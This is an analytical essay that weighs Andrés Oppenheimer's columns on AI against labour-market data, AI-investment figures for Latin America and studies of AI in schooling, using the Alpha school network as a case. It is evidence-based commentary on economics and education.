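Even so, Acemoglu's theory supports part of the comparison. Ford's method made cars so much cheaper that millions of people bought one for the first time, and all those cars needed roads and tyres. The self-checkout is a good example of so-so automation. It saves the shop some wages, partly by having customers do the scanning, but it hardly makes food cheaper, and people don't eat more because of it. Whether an invention is so-so depends on how much it saves and what new demand it creates, and old machines could be so-so too. Oppenheimer's argument depends on AI resembling the checkout more than the assembly line, but he doesn't try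 to show that it does.

The consultancy McKinsey expects an outcome closer to that of the assembly line. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, many of them in health care, construction and management. But they estimate that about 11 million people in shrinking occupations may have to move to new jobs, and that only one worker in seven could do so with little or no retraining. McKinsey also produced one of the alarming forecasts in the 2018 book, so its more hopeful numbers also deserve some caution.

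### Young workers since the column

Much better evidence for the column's main claim appeared three months later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, studied ADP payroll data covering more than 25 million American workers. EnSegundos (2025) reports that they found a 13% fall in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while experienced workers suffered less. By November they had revised the figure to 16% for those aged 22 to 25, according to NTD's *Hiring Outlook for College Graduates Worst in 5 Years, US Employers Say*. This decline is relative to other workers and does not mean that 16% of these young workers lost their jobs. Harvard researchers who followed 62 million workers at 285,000 firms also found that junior positions had been shrinking since 2023 at companies that adopted AI.

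Others blame the economy. The economist Brad DeLong argued in August 2025 that uncertainty over trade, immigration, inflation and technology had led companies to freeze hiring, which hurts newcomers most (Fortune, 2025). *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, makes a similar case with later data. Employers were hiring less in every industry, including those that employ few young graduates, and the information sector, which many people consider heavily exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

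EPI's argument explains much of the general weakness, but comparing industries is an imprecise way to test for AI's effects. Accountants, junior lawyers and customer-service staff work in every industry, so the comparison can miss what happens to particular occupations. The Stanford economists compare occupations and age groups directly, which is closer to Oppenheimer's claim, but their results may partly reflect other causes. Software companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

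Studies that find no effect often don't measure hiring. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, and a colleague found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours in exposed work, and Ma quotes him as calling the transition much smaller and slower than the technology's potential would suggest. But the earnings of people who already have jobs are little evidence about applicants who aren't hired, and the same is true of The Insider's observation in mid-2026 that AI had caused no meaningful rise in unemployment in the United States or Europe.

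In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise its findings in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

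The 1.5 million figure covers all ages and assumes that the old trend would have continued. The report's figures on job advertisements are more relevant to Oppenheimer's argument. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but in the economy as a whole it had barely changed. That suggests AI has made it somewhat harder for beginners to get jobs in those industries, though the researchers say interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain part of the missing jobs.

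In December 2025 a LinkedIn executive told Fortune that businesses adopting AI were hiring more people, especially in sales and business development. Fortune (2026) reported the following June that the accountancy firm PwC had found headcount growing faster at companies that use AI heavily than at those least exposed to it, but also a shift towards senior staff. The shift fits Acemoglu's division between experienced and young workers, and shows that beginners can lose ground even while total employment grows.

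Oppenheimer's claim that AI would hurt beginners more than experienced professionals has therefore held up fairly well, though he did not have the evidence that now supports it. But his warning of an imminent crisis has not held up. According to the New York Fed, unemployment among recent graduates was about 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, almost the same as a year earlier. Of those with jobs, 41.5% were in work that does not usually require a degree, slightly fewer than before.

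### The advice he kept

In the column, Oppenheimer keeps two remedies from 2018, flexibility and better schooling. He adds Acemoglu's call for specialised skills and a demand that high schools and colleges teach students to use AI as a working tool, "not just as an enhanced Google search engine". He hopes this would let graduates take jobs that used to require two or three years' experience.

That hope is reasonable and is consistent with the call-centre results. *The Expertise Upheaval* (Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) also finds that AI opens some occupations to newcomers by lowering technical barriers, but removes the junior tasks through which people used to learn other occupations. Ramírez and colleagues report that employers' demand for AI skills has grown elevenfold since 2022.

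Acemoglu's advice to specialise is harder to follow because people gain much of their expertise in the entry-level jobs that Oppenheimer thinks are disappearing. A law firm that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced lawyers. ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argues that a firm with more business than its staff can handle must train newcomers or lose sales to a competitor that does. ITIF also offers to bet against Senator Mark Warner's prediction that unemployment among recent graduates will reach 30% or 35% before 2028. Competition makes such a collapse unlikely, but ITIF overlooks the risk that trained staff will leave. Each firm may prefer to let its rivals pay for training and then hire the people they trained.

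Oppenheimer also writes that a degree is more important than ever because graduates are much less likely to be unemployed. They still have an advantage, but it has been shrinking. JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year* puts unemployment among people of similar age without a four-year degree at 7.2% in early 2026, down from 7.7%. It also cites Murat Tasci, who wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland that the gap between workers with and without degrees was the narrowest since the late 1970s.

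All this advice is aimed at students and schools, although Acemoglu had blamed the people who decide what AI is for. Better training helps a graduate compete for a job but does little to increase the number of jobs. The column does not mention the basic income that Oppenheimer considered in 2018. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, has since proposed a more ambitious plan. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create paid jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose their jobs.

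## Latin America's lag in AI, and AI in schools

In his July 2025 column *The AI revolution is leaving Latin America behind*, Oppenheimer argues that a "catastrophic lag" in AI is the biggest threat facing the region and that its presidents hardly mention it. He cites a study for the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) that found the region has 6.3% of the world economy but only 1.6% of AI investment. If nothing changes, he expects massive job losses, slower growth and a new wave of migration.

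Several technology entrepreneurs had told Oppenheimer that the region was too far behind to compete and should concentrate on food, energy, other commodities and tourism. He named only Luis von Ahn, the Guatemalan-born founder of the language app Duolingo. Von Ahn knew of no large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, developed in Latin America. He thought countries investing in call centres were wasting their time, because the centres would probably vanish within five years. He would rather see AI applications for farming and tourism, since "humans will keep eating avocados".

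Raúl Katz of Columbia University, a co-author of the ECLAC study, replied that even farmers need AI, for example to measure soil moisture and calculate how much seed and fertiliser to use. More than 95% of the region's companies are small or medium-sized, and Katz saw their lack of money and skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than a shortage of data centres. He proposed technology institutes in every country, like those in Germany and Japan, to help small firms adopt AI, and called for higher college graduation rates. Oppenheimer agrees with Katz, and thinks the region need not choose between commodities and technology but should use AI to make every industry more productive.

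Much of this continues the 2018 book, in which he already expected automation to hurt developing countries most. He worried largely about factory robots then, but now worries about software that does office and call-centre work. His remedies have changed more, from advice mostly for workers, students and schools to a call for countries to help companies adopt AI.

### How large the gap is

The figures come from *Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (Jung and Katz, 2025), which uses data from the market-research firm IDC. The data cover spending on AI servers, software, cloud tools and related services, so they measure what each region buys rather than what it invents. Latin America spent $2.6 billion in 2023, or 1.56% of the world total. Oppenheimer copies the numbers accurately, apart from a small difference for the United States ($78 billion in the column,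 $76.1 billion in the study).

To match its share of the world economy, the region would have had to spend about four times as much (6.3 divided by 1.56). Jung and Katz put the target at $10.5 billion. By their country figures, Brazil and Chile would have had to spend a little over three times as much, and Argentina seven times.

That is a demanding standard, because richer countries tend to spend a larger share of their income on AI, so a middle-income region is likely to fall below the world average. The United States alone accounted for nearly half of all spending, and some of the servers its companies bought serve customers abroad. Oppenheimer also correctly reports that AI spending fell in Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Peru between 2019 and 2023, but in all four it had started rising again by 2021 or 2022.

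The data were also two years old when he used them, and they captured little of the boom that followed ChatGPT. In *Who captures value in the AI economy?* (2026), Sebastián Rovira, an ECLAC economist who helped coordinate the earlier study, puts the region's 2025 spending at $11.3 billion, or 2.6% of the world total. If his figures are comparable with that study's, the region now spends more than Jung and Katz's target for 2023 but still has less than half the share its economy would suggest, because North America's spending has grown so much. A regional AI index published by ECLAC (2025) shows a wider gap, with Latin America receiving 1.12% of global AI investment while producing 6.6% of global GDP, a nearly sixfold difference. The size of the lag depends on what is counted, but it is large by all three measures.

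People in the region use AI heavily, generating 14% of the world's AI traffic with 11% of its users, according to Rovira. Companies are further behind, with 9.1% having adopted AI, compared with 20.2% in the OECD. *Will AI Boost Productivity—or Widen Inequality?* (2026), from the Inter-American Development Bank, puts adoption much higher, at around 80% of firms, probably because it counts any use of an AI tool. But only 23% of firms reported economic benefits and 6% a significant impact. Both sources support Katz's point that the main problem is what companies are able to do with AI.

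The economic gain from spending more is harder to estimate. Jung and Katz estimate from data on 26 countries that 1% more AI spending goes with 0.036% more GDP. By that estimate, a $196 million rise in Mexico's yearly AI spending between 2019 and 2023 added $21 billion to its economy, which is hard to believe because it is more than a hundred times the added spending. Jung and Katz tried to correct for the possibility that growth leads to AI spending, but their estimate probably still includes the effects of other things that fast-growing countries were doing. They also cite a forecast by Acemoglu, whose doubts had influenced Oppenheimer two months earlier, that AI will raise productivity by just 0.71% over a decade.

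Jung and Katz found that AI seems to have made workers with degrees more productive, but they warn that it may harm those without degrees, whom skilled workers and machines can replace. In his column, Oppenheimer presents AI adoption as protection against job losses and does not mention that it can also cause them, for example when a company automates its billing, as Katz recommends.

The column also oversimplifies the case for more graduates. Oppenheimer contrasts the 52% of Americans over 25 who have a degree with 22% of Brazilians and Mexicans. But in the same table of the study, Germany, which Katz cites as a model, has 34%, less than Chile's 38%. Practical help for small firms may matter more than degrees, and governments could provide it sooner.

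### Whether the region will lose more jobs or fewer

By July 2024, the Argentine economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati had made a more hopeful case in *Why AI May Be Better for Latin America Than You Think*. He recalled an earlier consensus that automation would replace medium-skilled jobs, and that displaced workers would then compete for low-skilled work and drive down its pay. A new International Monetary Fund (IMF) report added to his sense that the region, although poorly prepared, might lose less from AI than economists had thought.

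AI is likely to have a high impact on less than half of Latin America's jobs, a lower share than in Britain or the United States, according to the IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Boost Productivity in Latin America* (2025). The main reason for the lower share is that more than half of the region's employment is informal, meaning jobs without contracts or benefits. Chatbots pose little threat to street vendors, for example. The IMF expects workers in about half of the affected jobs, such as those in health care, to become more productive without large job losses. The World Bank estimates that AI could fully automate 2% to 5% of the region's jobs, though it considers the outlook for many others uncertain. Given these estimates, Oppenheimer's phrase "massive job losses" seems exaggerated.

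However, low exposure has drawbacks. Informal businesses rarely adopt new technology, so the IMF expects countries with many of them to miss some of the growth AI could bring. The World Bank finds that younger, urban, educated workers in formal jobs are most at risk, especially in banking, finance and public administration. Losing even a small share of these jobs would hurt a region that has few of them.

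Levy Yeyati is also closer to Oppenheimer than the title of his article suggests. At an event described in the Georgetown Americas Institute's *AI and the Future of Work in Latin America* (2025), he said that AI was eliminating jobs in call centres and back offices, and that displaced workers often have no access to retraining or unemployment benefits. He warned governments not to wait and see what happens. He told El Cronista that he was not apocalyptic about work, but complained that nobody in the region outside Brazil and Chile was discussing AI policy. Oppenheimer's complaint about silent presidents is therefore fair. By Rovira's count, nine of 19 countries have a national AI strategy, but most of these lack a budget or targets.

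The two men disagree mainly about how many jobs will go, and the existing estimates cannot settle it because they measure what AI might do to an occupation. *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America* (Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues, 2025) combines four such measures with household surveys from 14 countries, but it also estimates only potential effects. Better evidence would come from tracking employment and pay over several years, as the Stanford economists did with American payrolls, and including informal workers. If Levy Yeyati's hopeful view is right, the damage should stay within a fairly small group of office occupations. If Oppenheimer is right, former office workers will crowd into informal jobs and push down pay there, and companies that don't use AI will lose orders to foreign competitors that do.

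Call centres are a good early test because they are highly exposed to AI and many work for foreign clients who can easily switch suppliers. According to an opinion article in El Cronista, Mexico's call centres employed more than 700,000 people by 2019, and AI has cut the need for human agents by up to 30%. The article is weak evidence for the 30% figure, and a fall of that size would still be a long way from Von Ahn's forecast, which runs until 2030. But Von Ahn, Levy Yeyati and the IMF all consider these jobs vulnerable, so Oppenheimer had good reason to question new investment in call centres.

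### A school with two hours of lessons

Oppenheimer's *AI-powered schools arrive in Florida. Revolution or risk for kids?*, from September 2025, is about Alpha, a network of private schools that had just opened in Miami. Alpha promises that children can finish their academic work in two hours each morning. They spend the afternoon in workshops on subjects such as public speaking, personal finance, coding and entrepreneurship. Instead of teachers, the schools have "guides", adults who supervise the children's work and run the workshops.

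In the morning each child works alone on a laptop. The software looks for gaps in what the child knows and chooses lessons to fill them, and the guides help children who need it. Joshua Lesnie, the head guide in Miami, told CBS News that the AI works in the background, detecting when a pupil is stuck and supplying suitable material (*Alpha School Miami using AI to help guide academics*).

Tasha Arnold, Alpha's director, told Oppenheimer that two hours are enough because the software tailors each lesson to the child, while a teacher has to give the whole class the same one. She added that children cannot concentrate on a subject for more than an hour or two. He asked whether students would copy answers from ChatGPT and become lazy. Arnold said that Alpha bans chatbots for this reason and that its own software keeps giving students questions until they get the answers right. She said that the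 school ranks very high in standardised tests.

The critics he consulted doubted that the method would work for most children. Emiliana Vegas, a professor of education at Harvard, said Alpha's pupils are very different from most public school pupils. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said early evidence showed that young people who let AI think for them don't develop their ability to learn. Other experts thought that pupils with access to ChatGPT would use it whatever the rules, and that more screen time could become addictive and harm children emotionally.

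Oppenheimer writes that he had long been "a big fan of using technology in schools" but has grown warier since AI arrived. He thinks Alpha may be the future, but that schools like it could turn into "career boot camps" that neglect moral values, empathy and civility.

This is a notable change, because Alpha's guides resemble the motivators and moral guides that Oppenheimer, in his 2018 book, expected teachers to become. Arnold stresses the motivation, but Oppenheimer finds the moral guidance lacking. He gives no evidence that Alpha's pupils lack empathy, however, and the workshops are not all about careers. CBS News mentions gardening, and The Washington Times (2025) mentions a five-mile bike ride. Oppenheimer also doesn't explain how pupils at a school that bans chatbots would learn to use AI as a working tool, which he had urged schools to teach four months earlier.

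### What the evidence on learning shows

Alpha's test results are weak evidence about its software. The Miami school charges $40,000 to $50,000 a year, and some other campuses in the network charge up to $75,000. People familiar with the programme told The Washington Times that Alpha's pupils test in the top 1% to 2%, but children from wealthy, educated families usually do well at any school. Alpha's leaders told CBS News that the model works best for self-motivated children who are comfortable working alone. Even if pupils do learn faster there, the cause could be the guides, the families or the way pupils are selected.

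Random admission would help separate these explanations. One of Alpha's founders, MacKenzie Price, also co-founded Unbound Academy, a free online school in Arizona that uses the two-hour method and planned to take up to 250 children. If more children apply than it can accept, a lottery would let researchers compare similar children inside and outside the school. The comparison would test the software without Alpha's campuses or fees, though still only among families who wanted an online school.

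In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed studies of generative AI in education. They found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection could reliably separate cause from effect. Many of the 52 involved university students, and the review excluded software that does not generate new content, so this research on other products is only indirect evidence of what to expect from Alpha.

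It gives more support to Winthrop. Students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but then did worse on a surprise test. Another study, of an American mathematics platform, supports the warning that pupils will turn to ChatGPT if they can. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on written practice problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on written problems than on graph problems in supervised exams.

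Oppenheimer's own example is less convincing. He cites an MIT study as evidence that chatbots are likely to reduce students' cognitive skills. Walker and colleagues count it among earlier studies in which students who had used general chatbots did worse without them, but newer experiments suggest the opposite. In one, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar subject with either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more both immediately afterward and a week later. In any case, the MIT study tested the kind of tool that Alpha bans.

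The studies closest to Alpha's method found modest gains. In a five-month programming course, 770 Taiwanese high-school students used the same AI tutor, but for some of them the software chose the order of the exercises based on how they were working. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in an exam without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. In an American experiment, an AI tutor helped middle-school pupils with the mathematics they had practised, but only if they had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. This supports Alpha's practice of requiring children to understand something before they continue, but the experiment found no significant overall improvement in a later test.

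Neither result comes close to showing that two hours of software can replace a day of lessons. Walker and colleagues also find no evidence that learning gains last, and little evidence on whether AI widens or narrows the gap between richer and poorer pupils. *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026), from Winthrop's institution, Brookings, is more pessimistic. After a year-long study, it concluded that on the current path the risks of generative AI for students outweigh the benefits, but that there is still time to change course.

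Oppenheimer's fears about empathy and screen addiction remain largely untested. The Stanford review includes experiments in which apps designed for wellbeing made university students more resilient or socially confident, but it has little evidence on how using AI for everyday lessons affects children's social and emotional development.
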